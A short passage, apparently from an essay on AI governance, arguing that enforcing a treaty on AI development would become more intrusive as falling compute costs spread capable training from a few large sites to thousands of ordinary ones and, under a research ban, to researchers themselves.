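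Enforcement would also become more intrusive as chips and algorithms improved. At the rate Pilz and colleagues found, the cost of a given result falls about 160-fold in four years. If a dangerous model needed 100,000 chips today, it would need only about 600 chips of the same price four years later. Inspectors who began by watching a few dozen enormous sites would have to watch thousands of ordinary ones. If the agreement also banned research on algorithms, as Yudkowsky and Soares propose, they would have to watch researchers too.
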